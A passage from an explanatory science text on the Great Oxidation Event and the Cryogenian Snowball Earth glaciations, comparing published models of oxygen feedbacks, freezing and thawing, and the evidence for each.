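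In one of their main examples *r* is less than a ten-thousandth of *N*, but it still matters because it sets the amount of methane. Cutting *r* to a quarter cuts the methane to a quarter, and the rate of destruction at any given oxygen level falls to (1/4)^0.7, or 38 per cent, of its former value.

The jump comes from Ψ, which does not change steadily as oxygen rises. At very low levels, more oxygen means faster destruction, a negative feedback that keeps oxygen scarce. Above about 10⁻⁵ PAL the ozone layer reverses this:

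1. Ultraviolet light splits water vapour in the lower atmosphere, producing hydroxyl, a highly reactive fragment of the water molecule.
2. Hydroxyl attacks methane and starts a chain of reactions that uses up oxygen.
3. As oxygen increases, some of it forms ozone high in the atmosphere, and the ozone blocks ultraviolet light.
4. Less hydroxyl forms, so methane reacts more slowly and uses up less oxygen.
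5. Oxygen rises further and makes more ozone.

This positive feedback is strong enough to prevent any lasting balance at intermediate oxygen levels. The model has a low-oxygen state below 10⁻⁵ PAL and a high-oxygen state above 5 × 10⁻³ PAL, at least 500 times higher. Negative feedback from living things limits the rise. Methane-eating bacteria become effective above about 2 × 10⁻⁴ PAL, and oxygen-breathing decomposers become effective near 0.01 PAL. Both use up oxygen before it can reach the air.

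Over a range of conditions both states are stable, and the air stays in whichever one it is already in. Goldblatt and colleagues tried two ways of pushing it out of the low-oxygen state. One was to cut the supply of oxygen-consuming material to a quarter, which the decline of iron formations suggests may have happened. The other was to increase photosynthesis by 3 per cent. Oxygen took about 150,000 years to rise if only the supply of material changed, and 50,000 years with a disturbance to the carbon cycle. Methane also fell by a factor of two to six, which may have cooled the planet enough to cause an ice age.

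A 3 per cent increase in photosynthesis would shift the carbon isotopes in limestone by 0.23 parts per thousand, less than the scatter in the measurements. If a change that small set off the rise in oxygen, geologists may never find it. Goldblatt and colleagues think that *r* first declined until both low-oxygen and high-oxygen states were possible, and that one of many ordinary fluctuations in the carbon cycle then pushed the atmosphere into the high-oxygen state.

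Once oxygen is high, raising *r* back to the value at which the jump occurred has little effect, because the ozone layer is now in place and methane reacts slowly. *r* would have to rise much further for oxygen to collapse, and the collapse would take 3 to 7 million years. This is hysteresis, as with the frozen planet in the one-equation climate model.

### Is the jump sudden, reversible or fitful?

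Later models conflict with parts of this picture. Besides the model of Olejarz and colleagues, the main ones to compare are in *Rapid timescale for an oxic transition during the Great Oxidation Event* (Wogan, Catling and colleagues, 2022) and *The Great Oxidation Event (GOE)* (Ingersoll, 2025).

| Model | What reinforces the rise | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Goldblatt and colleagues | Ozone protects methane and oxygen from reacting | Sudden, and hard to reverse |
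| Olejarz and colleagues | Oxygen destroys the iron that rival bacteria need | Gradual and reversible, or sudden with hysteresis |
| Wogan and colleagues | Ozone, as in Goldblatt's model | Sudden, quick to reverse, and possibly fitful |
| Ingersoll | Breathing oxygen yields far more energy | Sudden, with hysteresis |

Olejarz and colleagues begin with competition in the sea between cyanobacteria and older photosynthetic bacteria. The older bacteria take electrons from dissolved iron or similar substances and release no oxygen. Cyanobacteria take electrons from water, which never runs out, and release oxygen. Both need phosphate. While iron is plentiful, the older bacteria use up the phosphate and cyanobacteria stay rare. When the supply of iron falls far enough relative to that of phosphate, the older bacteria run short of iron before phosphate, and cyanobacteria take over.

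Oxygen speeds up the takeover, since it rusts the remaining iron. Whether this makes the change sudden depends on how quickly geological processes remove oxygen. If *b* is that rate, *c* is the growth rate of cyanobacteria and *a* is their output of oxygen, the change is sudden when

$$b < c\,(a - 1)$$

In one example, *a* and *c* are both 10, so the dividing line is *b* = 90, and the phosphate supply is 80 (all in arbitrary units). At *b* = 80, cyanobacteria take over abruptly when the iron supply falls below 89.9, but the older bacteria regain dominance only if it rises above 98.8. At *b* = 100 there is no such gap. The two kinds coexist while the iron supply is between 82.6 and 89.9, and the mixture shifts smoothly in either direction. The same bacteria can therefore produce a runaway or a gentle transition, depending on *b*, a rate set by the planet. Nobody knows what that rate was at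 2.4 Ga well enough to tell which occurred.

Ingersoll proposes that the crucial feedback was inside the cell. Breathing oxygen yields about 15 times as much energy from sugar as getting by without it, and in cyanobacteria respiration and photosynthesis share some of the same machinery. More oxygen would therefore give cyanobacteria more energy, with which they could make more oxygen. The switch comes at the *Pasteur point*, the concentration at which microbes change over to breathing oxygen. Ingersoll puts it at 1.2 millibars, against about 210 in today's air. The model is a single equation:

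$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[V\,\{1 + f(P)\} - P\Big]$$

*P* is the oxygen pressure in millibars, and *V* is the pressure at which it would settle without the feedback. The amplification *f* rises from almost 0 well below the Pasteur point to 15 well above it, and τ sets the speed of adjustment.

Ingersoll's curve for *f* gives both thresholds. As *V* slowly increases, oxygen rises gradually with it until *V* reaches about 0.99, when oxygen jumps from 1.3 millibars to about 16. If *V* then falls, oxygen stays high until *V* drops to about 0.22. At *V* = 0.5, oxygen could hold steady at either 0.51 or 8 millibars, depending on whether it was low or high beforehand.

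Ingersoll acknowledges that the curve has no physical basis, and tuned it so that the jump would occur at the right time. Cyanobacteria also could not have used the feedback while there was too little oxygen to breathe. Ingersoll answers that the feedback could have operated inside bubbles in *stromatolites*, layered mounds that microbial mats build, while the outside air held almost no oxygen. The Pasteur point is also several thousand times higher than the oxygen level at which the sulfur signal disappears, so the sharp end of that signal is poor evidence for a jump at the Pasteur point, which would have come later.

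Wogan and colleagues did the most detailed work on the air. Earlier models had mostly calculated steady states, whereas theirs followed the chemistry through time at every height in the atmosphere. When they cut the flow of methane from the surface by 4 per cent, oxygen rose from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ of its present level in 3,500 years. It took that long mainly because the methane and other reactive gases already in the air had to be removed. With a cut of 8 per cent, oxygen continued to rise to about 2 per cent of its present level over some 300,000 years.

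Wogan and colleagues then reversed the changes. Oxygen collapsed in 700 years in the first case and 40,000 in the second, considerably faster than it had risen. This conflicts seriously with the result of Goldblatt and colleagues, in which the collapse takes millions of years. Part of the reason is probably that Wogan and colleagues directly changed the flow of gases from living things. That flow is hundreds of times larger than the supply of iron and other material from rocks and the Earth's interior, so changing it by a few per cent can remove oxygen from the air much faster than geological changes can.

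Their model also allows steady states at intermediate oxygen levels, but these are extremely sensitive to small changes in methane. When they started with oxygen at roughly 10⁻⁶ PAL and made the flow of methane rise and fall by 5 per cent every 10,000 years, oxygen swung across nearly four orders of magnitude, from almost none to about 5 × 10⁻⁴ PAL. Larger variations in methane, of 17 and 20 per cent, had no noticeable effect when the starting level of oxygen was about a hundred times lower or a thousand times higher.

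At intermediate oxygen levels, the air holds little oxygen and little methane, so a slight imbalance between their flows soon uses up one of them. Variations of this size are ordinary, since ice ages have changed the natural flow of methane by about 25 per cent over the past 650,000 years. A very large volcanic eruption could also reduce oxygen from about 10⁻⁴ of the present atmospheric level to almost nothing in a century.

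Wogan and colleagues left out the response of living things. More oxygen would have reduced the flow of methane and helped oxygen-breathing microbes spread, and either change could have made a single rise permanent. Wogan and colleagues still consider a single rise plausible.

### One rise or several?

Oxygen may have risen and fallen several times before it stayed in the air. In South Africa, the sulfur signal disappears at the boundary between two rock formations that are about 2.32 billion years old, and geologists first thought that oxygen rose once, over 1 to 10 million years. Later work found an earlier disappearance. *A 200-million-year delay in permanent atmospheric oxygenation* (Poulton, Bekker and Cumming, 2021) dates the first rise to about 2.43 billion years ago and describes fluctuations after it. The paper reports signs, in sediments 2.3 to 2.2 billion years old, that the air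 lost its oxygen about five times. On this account, oxygen became permanent only about 2.2 billion years ago.

The atmosphere may have returned to a low-oxygen state several times before that state ended for good. These episodes also seem to coincide with changes in climate. Oxygen peaked between glaciations, according to *A nutrient control on oxygenation dynamics during Earth's Great Oxidation Episode*.

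The signals may have returned for another reason. Once the air contained some oxygen, that oxygen would have weathered older rocks on land, and rivers could have carried their ancient sulfur into new sediments. The signal would then reappear even though the air still contained oxygen. Geologists call this the crustal memory effect. *Globally asynchronous sulphur isotope signals require re-definition of the Great Oxidation Event* gives some evidence for it. In Western Australia the signal lasts, with several interruptions, from about 2.45 Ga until after 2.31 Ga, and its timing differs in South Africa and North America. Winds mix the air around the world within a few years, so changes in the air alone can't easily explain differences between continents.

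However, Uveges, Izon and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling discrepant minor sulfur isotope records of the Great Oxidation Event*, corrected for gaps and biases in the record and found that the memory effect is barely detectable worldwide. That makes a returning signal better evidence of a real loss of oxygen. But in earlier work on sulfur from the same period, Izon and other colleagues did not find the fluctuations that Poulton and colleagues reported. The rock record is patchy and comes from few places, and its layers are difficult to match between sites. In late 2025, *Onset of persistent surface ocean oxygenation during the Great Oxidation Event* still described little consensus about how fast or how far oxygen rose.

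The models don't show whether oxygen rose once or several times. But oxygen would have been difficult to remove once it reached Goldblatt's high state, so if it came and went, its level was probably in the fragile range that Wogan and colleagues identified. They estimate that oxygen eventually had to exceed about 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻³ PAL to persist through later eruptions and climate cycles.

### Was there an oxygen holocaust?

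Popular accounts often present the rise of oxygen as the first and worst mass extinction. Its nicknames include "Oxygen Catastrophe" and "Oxygen Holocaust". Discover's *Earth's First Stable Dose of Oxygen Nearly Ended All Life* states that it killed off countless species, and quotes the geochemist Simon Poulton saying it could be called "the biggest poisoning event of Earth's history". Peter Ward uses the event as evidence for the Medea hypothesis.

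Rising oxygen probably killed some of the life already there, but there is no direct evidence of a mass extinction. Oxygen and the reactive molecules it forms inside cells damage enzymes and other essential parts, and most life at the time had evolved without much of it. Palaeontologists recognise later mass extinctions because shells and bones that are common in one layer are missing from the next, but microbes of this age rarely left fossils that anyone can assign to a species. Sequencing genomes doesn't help, because a lineage that died out completely has no living descendants to sequence. No existing method can count the species that oxygen killed, and the number could be very large or fairly small.

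Biologists can study how life might have coped. Cyanobacteria, which produced the oxygen, were the first organisms exposed to its toxic effects. *How did life survive Earth's great oxygenation?* (2016) argues that they protected themselves with chemical systems that had evolved for other purposes but also neutralised reactive forms of oxygen. More specialised defences came later. Many bacteria today carry enzymes such as superoxide dismutase and catalase, which break down two of oxygen's most harmful by-products.

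Some bacteria may have been breathing oxygen before the event. In *Noncanonical genetic markers resolve the pre-GOE emergence of aerobic bacteria*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a machine-learning model to predict whether a bacterium lives with oxygen, using 40 widely shared genes, only five of which have a direct role in handling oxygen. They applied the model to 80,787 genomes and traced the trait back through the family tree to ancestral bacteria. Using a *molecular clock*, which converts genetic differences into time, they estimated that the first oxygen-breathing bacteria appeared at about 2.7 Ga, 200 to 400 million years before the event. These bacteria would have lived in the oxygen oases.

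Davín and colleagues (2025), in *A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation*, also conclude that some lineages used oxygen early, probably including the ancestor of cyanobacteria. Gizmodo's *Ancient bacteria were breathing long before oxygen became abundant* reports that they date the first such lineage to between 3.22 and 3.25 billion years ago. Davín and colleagues infer that most major groups of bacteria began without using oxygen and adopted it after oxygen levels rose.

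Trost and colleagues reject the early dates. They traced the enzymes that bacteria use to breathe oxygen and concluded that all of them arose after the rise in oxygen had begun. They consider molecular clocks unreliable here because bacteria often pass these genes to unrelated species, and because the clocks depend on disputed evidence of early oxygen. Liao and colleagues partly avoid the first problem by relying mostly on other genes, but they still need dates to set the clock.

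Trost and colleagues assumed that the enzymes were no older than the Great Oxidation Event, so their results are not independent evidence of this. Davín and colleagues also used the event to set their clock, assuming that most bacteria adapted to oxygen after it. Their finding that most groups did so therefore partly reflects that assumption.

Prior exposure to oxygen would have reduced the death toll of any oxygen holocaust. If oxygen-tolerant bacteria were already widespread in small oases, many of the necessary genes existed before the air changed, and bacteria could pass them around. If Trost and colleagues are right, life had to develop ways of using oxygen during and after the event. Even then it had time, because bacteria that divide once a day go through 18 million generations in 50,000 years, the shorter of Goldblatt's estimates for the rise.

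Many microbes also had no need to adapt, because oxygen did not reach them. It could not penetrate far into mud, and much of the deep sea remained without it. Liao and colleagues classified 38,775 of their genomes, nearly half, as belonging to bacteria that live without oxygen, and their reconstruction shows that such bacteria remained diverse throughout the planet's oxygenation. The share among sequenced genomes does not measure the share among living bacteria, let alone ancient ones, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that oxygen nearly wiped out everything that could not breathe it.

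Oxygen probably displaced the older bacteria from the sunlit surface of the sea and drove some lineages extinct. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists use the Great Oxidation Event*, oxygen-using lineages then diversified faster than the others, which would have shifted the balance further in their favor without any mass death.

### A collapse at the wrong end

The one large disaster that researchers have inferred came at the end of the event, more than 300 million years after oxygen first rose. In *A productivity collapse to end Earth's Great Oxidation*, Hodgskiss, Crockford and colleagues (2019) studied crystals of barite, a sulfate mineral, from the Belcher Islands in Canada's Hudson Bay and concluded that photosynthesis across the planet fell by more than 80 per cent.

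The method uses a rare isotope, oxygen-17. Reactions involving ozone and carbon dioxide in the upper atmosphere leave oxygen gas with slightly less oxygen-17. Photosynthesis adds oxygen without this shortage, so when it slows, it dilutes the altered oxygen less and the shortage in the air grows. Some of this oxygen ends up in sulfate when pyrite weathers on land, and the mineral barite can preserve that sulfate.

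The nine large crystals had shortages of 0.55 to 0.78 parts per thousand, compared with about 0.52 in today's air. Only 8 to 15 per cent of the oxygen in such sulfate comes from the air, so if the rest had no shortage, the shortage in the air must have been at least 5 parts per thousand, about ten times today's.

The size of the shortage depends on how much carbon dioxide and oxygen the air contained as well as on the rate of photosynthesis, so it does not give that rate directly. The crystals come from a single layer in one area. They formed after the surrounding sediment had settled, so Hodgskiss and colleagues had to work out where the sulfate in them came from. They argue that it came from seawater of about 2.02 billion years ago, soon after the end of the event.

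Their explanation is that the plankton ran short of phosphorus. While oxygen was high, it weathered pyrite on land, producing acid that released phosphorus from rocks and fed the plankton. When the phosphorus supply later fell, photosynthesis fell too. This would fit the view of many geologists that oxygen overshot during the Great Oxidation Event and then dropped back. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* gives a peak of between 1 and 40 per cent of today's level, with an inferred collapse before 2.06 billion years ago. Others doubt that the overshoot happened, and ScienceAlert reported an analysis of Russian sedimentary rock that counts against it.

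The barite records a loss of photosynthesis, whereas the extinction 66 million years ago was a loss of species, so Stanford University's headline for the result, *Ancient die-off greater than the dinosaur extinction*, is misleading. A meadow that grows a fifth as much grass as before may still contain all its species. The collapse also would not support the idea that oxygen poisoned existing life, because it accompanied a shortage of nutrients and perhaps a fall in oxygen. Luo, Junium and colleagues (2018) argue in *Nitrogen fixation sustained productivity* that life remained productive just after oxygen first rose because microbes could take nitrogen from the air.

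### Regulation around a different level

Earth's air did not return to its earlier low oxygen level, apart from any brief returns before 2.2 billion years ago. Negative feedbacks kept working, but they began to hold oxygen near a new, higher level. Ono, Izon and colleagues (2024), in *Great oxidation event or episodes?*, suggest that phosphate recycling or rock weathering could have kept oxygen steady once it was high, so that removing it would have taken a larger disturbance than before.

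Trost and colleagues propose that the cyanobacteria that raised oxygen levels also limited them. Oxygen disables nitrogenase, the enzyme cyanobacteria use to take nitrogen from the air. At about 2 per cent oxygen, or 0.1 PAL, they would run short of nitrogen, grow more slowly and release less oxygen. On this view, the feedback kept oxygen from rising further for almost two billion years, until land plants began to add more. It would have stabilised oxygen without restoring the conditions earlier life was used to.

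Life persisted, even if photosynthesis later fell by more than 80 per cent. It is harder to judge how many of the existing lineages survived, because those that died out left no record. Among the known survivors, cyanobacteria spread across the surface of the sea, while other lineages acquired the ability to tolerate or breathe oxygen. In the model of Olejarz and colleagues, the older photosynthetic bacteria lose their dominance and remain only in small numbers, which depend on migrants from sheltered sites that the change has not reached.

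## How did Earth freeze over, and how did it thaw?

At least twice between 720 and 635 million years ago, during the Cryogenian period, ice spread from the poles into the tropics, stayed for millions of years and then melted. Unlike the buildup of oxygen in the air, which lasted, these episodes are about the closest thing in Earth's history to a full return after a runaway.

### Glaciers at sea level near the equator

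Glaciers leave distinctive rocks behind. Moving ice grinds up the ground and drops the debris as an unsorted mixture of mud, pebbles and boulders, which hardens into diamictite. Floating ice carries stones out to sea and releases them as it melts, leaving large "dropstones" embedded in fine mud. Hoffman, Abbot and colleagues (2017), in *Snowball Earth climate dynamics and Cryogenian geology-geobiology*, count more than 90 Cryogenian glacial formations on 22 ancient continents and continental fragments.

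Continents drift, so geologists use the magnetism of these rocks to estimate the latitude where they formed. Earth's magnetic field is level at the equator and steep near the poles, and magnetic minerals line up with it as a rock forms. Their magnetism shows that the Sturtian ice reached what is now the Yukon, in Canada, when that land lay at about 21° north, the latitude of Hawaii. Some Cryogenian glaciers rested on the sea floor, unlike today's glaciers near the equator, which are on high mountains.

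The rocks above and below the glacial layers also suggest that ice reached Earth's warmest regions. Many are thick carbonates (limestone and related rocks), which form mainly in the warmest parts of the sea and on broad, flat shelves with no mountains nearby. If ice covered these places, colder ones must have been frozen as well.

A rival explanation was that each continent froze at a different time, as it drifted through cold latitudes. This was hard to exclude because nobody had directly dated any of these deposits until 2004. Geologists have since dated volcanic ash and organic-rich sediments on several continents. The Sturtian glaciation began between 717.5 and 716.3 Ma and ended everywhere at about 659 Ma, and the Marinoan ended everywhere at about 635 Ma. The start of the Marinoan was uncertain by some 10 million years until Tasistro-Hart, Macdonald and colleagues dated ash from the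 first advance of the ice in Namibia (*Four-million-year Marinoan snowball shows multiple routes to deglaciation*, 2025). They conclude that the Marinoan lasted about 4 million years and the Sturtian 56 million.

On many continents, a layer of carbonate, a rock typical of warm water, lies directly on top of the last glacial debris. This layer is called a *cap carbonate*. The change from debris to carbonate is abrupt, and in the Marinoan case there is no sign of a gap in time between the two.

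### What a white planet does to its own temperature

The runaway cooling came from the *ice-albedo feedback*, in which spreading ice reflects more sunlight and so cools the planet further. Albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects.

A planet's temperature settles where the sunlight it absorbs equals the heat it radiates. With no greenhouse effect, that means

$$(1 - \alpha)\,\frac{S}{4} = \sigma T^4$$

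Here α is the albedo, *S* is the strength of sunlight, *T* is the temperature in kelvin, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The 4 appears because a sphere has four times the area of the disc of sunlight it blocks. The Sun was about 6 per cent dimmer in the Cryogenian than it is today, so *S* was about 1,285 watts per square metre.

With an albedo of 0.3, roughly that of the present Earth, the planet absorbs 225 watts per square metre and settles at 251 K, or −22°C. With an albedo of 0.6, a reasonable figure for cold bare ice, it absorbs 129 watts and settles at 218 K, or −55°C. Raising the albedo from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore cools the planet by 33 degrees, whereas the dimmer Sun alone cools it by only about 4.

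The greenhouse effect raises both temperatures. Today it adds about 33 degrees, which would bring the unfrozen planet to 11°C. It warms a frozen planet less, because cold air holds little water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas. *Polarized Signatures of Variable Worlds* (2025) models the Sturtian Earth at 227 K (−46°C), only 9 degrees above the temperature calculated without the greenhouse effect. *The supercontinent cycle and Earth's long‐term climate* gives a global average of about −50°C.

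In 1969 Mikhail Budyko and William Sellers independently built models that applied this balance at each latitude and let heat flow between latitudes. In these models, ice near the poles has a fairly small cooling effect because sunlight is weak there and a degree of latitude covers little area. As the ice advances, each further degree of latitude it covers has a larger area and stronger sunlight. At a critical latitude, about 30° in most later models, one more degree of ice cools the planet enough to freeze another degree. The gain has then reached 1, and the ice spreads to the equator without any further external cooling.

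### What pushed it over?

The dim Sun made Earth more vulnerable to freezing, but it can't be the whole cause. According to *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth* (2026), a simulated Earth with today's continents freezes over when sunlight falls to between 89.5 and 92 per cent of its present strength. With the Cryogenian continents, a smaller drop is enough. Sunlight during the Cryogenian was about 94 per cent as strong as today, but *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth* points out that it had been weaker still during the preceding billion years, when there were no such glaciations. The paper adds that extra carbon dioxide had probably made up for the missing sunlight.

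Geography probably brought the planet closer to freezing over. The supercontinent Rodinia was breaking up, mostly in the tropics. More rain reached land that had been far from the sea, so weathering removed more carbon dioxide from the air. Hoffman and colleagues also point to the lack of land near the poles. Ice that spreads over polar land slows weathering there, which lets carbon dioxide build up and limits the cooling. Ice that forms first on the sea does not have this effect.

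The Franklin eruptions then covered more than 3 million square kilometres of what is now northern Canada with basalt. Their best dates are indistinguishable from the start of the Sturtian. Basalt weathers quickly, so it could have drawn down carbon dioxide. The magma had also passed through sulfur-rich rocks, and sulfur gases high in the air form droplets that reflect sunlight. The match in timing is striking, but there was no comparable eruption at the start of the Marinoan, and most later eruptions in the tropics did not lead to an ice age.

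An asteroid could also have darkened the sky. *An 800-Million-Year-Old Impact Shower on the Terrestrial Planets* (2026) finds that debris from a broken asteroid was hitting Earth at a higher rate than usual in this period, but notes that no direct geological evidence connects an impact to either glaciation. Another possible cause of glaciation is excessive burial of organic carbon, as in the 2025 overshoot model.

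### When the speed of a change matters

These triggers differ in how fast they act, and that may matter as much as their size. In 2020, Arnscheidt and Rothman, in *Routes to global glaciation*, combined the ice-albedo feedback with the weathering thermostat in two equations, which can be written in simplified form as

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{S}{4}\big(1 - \alpha(T)\big) - R(T) + b\,\log\frac{P}{P_0}$$

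$$\frac{dP}{dt} = V - W(T, P)$$

In the first equation, the planet warms when absorbed sunlight exceeds the heat *R* that it radiates, and carbon dioxide *P* reduces that heat loss. *C* is the planet's capacity to store heat and *b* is the strength of the greenhouse effect. The second equation is the thermostat, where *V* is the volcanic supply of carbon dioxide and *W* is its removal by weathering. Temperature adjusts far faster than carbon dioxide does.

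In a modelling study, a simulated planet settled under sunlight of 1,280 watts per square metre, which then fell steadily to 1,275, a drop of 0.4 per cent. When the drop took 60,000 years, weathering slowed and enough carbon dioxide accumulated to keep the planet warm. When it took 40,000 years, carbon dioxide could not build up in time, so ice spread uncontrollably and the planet stayed frozen for millions of years.

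The warm climate remained a stable state throughout. Both runs ended with the same sunlight, and even the frozen planet eventually returned to that warm climate. Searching for the level of sunlight at which the warm state disappears would therefore not have revealed the danger. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, had named this kind of shift *rate-induced tipping* and demonstrated it in a simpler climate model.

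The 0.4 per cent figure applies to a model planet that began very close to the threshold for freezing over. IFLScience's *A Rapid Reduction In Sunlight May Have Triggered The Snowball Earth Events* describes another example from Arnscheidt, a 2 per cent fall in sunlight within 10,000 years. When sunlight falls much faster than the thermostat works, carbon dioxide hardly responds, so the total size of the fall determines whether the planet freezes.

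In the model, only changes to the planet's heat balance, such as those caused by sulfur droplets or a sudden loss of methane, can cause this kind of freeze. A change in the carbon supply, such as extra weathering of basalt, freezes the planet only if it is large enough to remove the stable warm state, and then one glaciation follows another until the carbon supply recovers. Arnscheidt and Rothman therefore favour heat-balance triggers, though they note that glaciers could strip away fresh basalt and so end the cycle.

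The thermostat was working throughout. *How did the snowball earths end?* compares it to the brakes on a truck that cannot stop in time.

### How volcanoes ended it

On a frozen planet it hardly ever rains and ice covers the land, so silicate weathering almost stops, but volcanoes keep releasing carbon dioxide. Walker, Hays and Kasting calculated in the 1981 paper that proposed the thermostat that, even at the present rate, volcanoes would put 1 bar of carbon dioxide into the air in 20 million years, about as much gas as today's atmosphere contains. In 1992, Joseph Kirschvink proposed that carbon dioxide had built up this way on a frozen Earth.

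The ice melts only at a much higher carbon dioxide level than the one at which it formed, an effect called hysteresis. In Arnscheidt and Rothman's model, with 1,280 watts per square metre of sunlight, Earth freezes over when carbon dioxide falls to about 0.001 bar, roughly four times the preindustrial level of 0.00028. Thomas (2026), in *The Maintenance and Restoration of Habitable Conditions on Terrestrial Planets*, puts the thaw at 0.1 to 0.3 bar, about 100 to 300 times the freezing level. Hoffman and colleagues give a lower range, 1 to 10 per cent of the air, and *Transient marine euxinia at the end of the terminal Cryogenian glaciation* gives more than 0.2 bar.

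At the rate estimated in 1981, 0.1 to 0.3 bar of carbon dioxide takes 2 to 6 million years to accumulate. The Marinoan glaciation lasted about 4 million years, a good match for a prediction made decades before anyone could date it, although the uncertainty in the threshold makes a match more likely.

The ice melts much faster than the carbon dioxide builds up. Once the tropical ocean starts to open, the dark water absorbs more sunlight, and the ice-albedo feedback runs in reverse. The ice edge retreats to high latitudes in about 2,000 years. The darker planet still has the high level of carbon dioxide that was needed to melt the ice, so it becomes extremely hot.

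Rain returns and falls on rock that glaciers have ground to powder. Weathering becomes intense, and the carbonate it produces settles in the sea on top of the glacial debris, which explains the cap carbonates. Thomas's model adds two stages because weathering on land isn't the only source of carbonate. Seawater reacted with the sea floor during the freeze, and afterwards meltwater floated on the denser, saltier ocean for perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 years before the two mixed.

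Limestone from Svalbard provides separate evidence for high carbon dioxide. It formed in a lake late in the Marinoan and has the largest known shortage of oxygen-17 of any rock on Earth. As with the barite from Hudson Bay, the size of the shortage depends on both carbon dioxide and photosynthesis, but Hoffman and colleagues take this and other measurements to imply about 100 times the present carbon dioxide level. Nearly all such evidence is from the Marinoan, because the Sturtian rocks lack the minerals that best preserve it.

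Hoffman and colleagues estimate that weathering took around 10 million years to bring carbon dioxide back down. *Moderate greenhouse climate and rapid carbonate formation after Marinoan snowball Earth* argues that the aftermath was milder and the carbonates formed quickly. Either way, life had to survive an abrupt switch from extreme cold to heat.

The thaw was a physical process that needed volcanoes, sunlight and a lack of rain, but did not require life. Kasting, writing in Nautilus, uses the cap carbonates as evidence that the carbon cycle can warm a cold planet without explicit help from life. The thaw also depended on Earth's circumstances, because in a very cold polar winter carbon dioxide can freeze and fall to the ground, which might remove the gas as fast as volcanoes supply it. Hoffman and colleagues find that the Cryogenian Earth was far from this danger. They are less confident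 about the glaciations of 2.4 billion years ago, when the Sun was about 10 per cent dimmer than in the Cryogenian.

### Why did the Sturtian last 56 million years?

The same arithmetic makes the Sturtian hard to explain. Over 56 million years, volcanoes erupting at the 1981 rate would have released 2.8 bar of carbon dioxide, more than nine times the top of Thomas's range. Either they released less, something removed the gas, the ice was harder to melt, or the planet did not stay frozen the whole time, and researchers have recently defended each of these explanations.

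Dutkiewicz, Merdith and colleagues (2024), in *Duration of Sturtian “Snowball Earth” glaciation*, argue that the supply of volcanic carbon was weak. In their plate reconstruction, the carbon released at mid-ocean ridges falls from about 23 to 7 million tonnes a year. Tasistro-Hart and colleagues calculate that a fall of about this size could prolong a snowball by tens of millions of years. They also warn that estimates of volcanic carbon emissions, even for today, are uncertain enough to span the whole range tested in the model.

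Trent Thomas and colleagues propose that the carbon dioxide was taken up at the sea floor, where seawater reacts with fresh volcanic rock. *Seafloor clues to Snowball Earth* (Bird, 2026) reports that this weathering would have had to run at 25 to 53 times its modern rate during the Sturtian, and at less than 15 times during the Marinoan. Thomas's team attributes the difference to very low sulfate in the Sturtian sea. Sulfate forms a mineral that clogs the pores of the sea floor, so with so little of it, more water could reach the rock. The proposal requires a very large increase in weathering. It also requires carbon dioxide to get from the air into the sea, which a complete lid of ice would prevent.

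Shintaro Kadoya and Mohit Melwani Daswani instead propose that weathering happened on land, beneath the ice. Heat from Earth's interior melts the base of a thick ice sheet, and the water runs through freshly crushed rock. *Subglacial Weathering May Have Slowed Earth's Escape From Snowball Earth* (Cowing, 2026) reports that, in favourable cases, weathering in their model removes carbon dioxide almost as fast as volcanoes supply it.

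A third possibility is that dust darkened the ice. Tasistro-Hart and colleagues calculate that lowering the planet's albedo from 0.64 to 0.59, which a band of dusty ice around the equator could do, would cut a snowball's duration to about a tenth. The effect is this large because the darker planet is about 7 degrees warmer before any greenhouse effect, and each doubling of carbon dioxide adds only a few degrees. If a doubling added 2 to 3 degrees, the whiter planet would need 5 to 11 times as much gas to reach the same temperature. On this view, a little dust could have ended the Marinoan early, while a cleaner, whiter planet would have stayed frozen.

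Charlotte Minsky and colleagues suggest that the Sturtian was several snowballs in a row. As Harvard SEAS's *A New Explanation for 'Snowball Earth'* describes it, weathering of the Franklin basalt froze the planet, volcanoes thawed it, and the basalt that emerged from the ice froze it again. Arnscheidt and Rothman's model produces the same repeated cycle when the carbon supply stays too low. This removes the puzzle of the Sturtian's length, because no single freeze has to last very long. But a thaw that hot should leave a cap carbonate, and Hoffman and colleagues reported in 2017 that nobody had found more than one within either glaciation. Until someone does, or shows why the earlier thaws would have left none, the single long freeze has the better geological support, even though its cause is still unclear.

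### Ice and oxygen: which came first?

The earlier glaciations, between about 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, overlap with the rise of oxygen, and at least one of them probably reached low latitudes. *Interaction between vegetation and Snowball phases in the late Proterozoic Earth* (2026) follows the usual explanation, that the new oxygen caused the ice by destroying the methane that had been warming the planet. If the methane vanished within a few thousand years, as some models of the oxygen rise imply, the thermostat would have had no time to replace it with carbon dioxide, and the glaciation would be a natural case of rate-induced freezing.

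Laakso and Schrag (2017), in *A theory of atmospheric oxygen*, propose the reverse order, in which snowballs triggered both great rises of oxygen, the first about 2.4 billion years ago and the second near the end of the Cryogenian glaciations. Their model has three stable levels of oxygen, at about a ten-millionth, 1 per cent and 60 per cent of the present level. Only a large disturbance, such as a snowball, moves the atmosphere from one level to the next.

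An earlier abstract, *Multiple Equilibria in pO2* (Laakso and Schrag, 2014), explains how oxygen rose each time. In the first rise, the frozen planet's air contains little water vapour and so produces little hydroxyl, the fragment that starts the destruction of oxygen. Oxygen builds up until it reaches the next stable level. In the second, plankton grow in gaps in the sea ice and release oxygen into the air, while the ice over the rest of the ocean keeps that oxygen away from the processes in the sea that normally regulate it. After the thaw, oxygen in the air stays at its new level.

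The idea is attractive because it accounts for two coincidences at once, but the stable levels depend on an assumed link between oxygen and the supply of phosphorus. Laakso and Schrag adjusted that link to match the geological record, and they say the match is not evidence that the link exists. The order of events is also in doubt. They place the first snowball just before the rise of oxygen, while the methane explanation needs it just after. Both could have happened, because there were several glaciations within about 200 million years and oxygen may have risen and fallen more than once during that time. Arnscheidt and Rothman offer a third explanation, in which any sufficiently fast change from one warm state to another can freeze the planet on the way.

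### A sealed ocean or a strip of open water?

In a "hard" snowball, ice hundreds of metres thick covers the entire ocean. In some climate models, the freezing stops earlier and leaves a *waterbelt*, a strip of open or thinly frozen sea around the equator.

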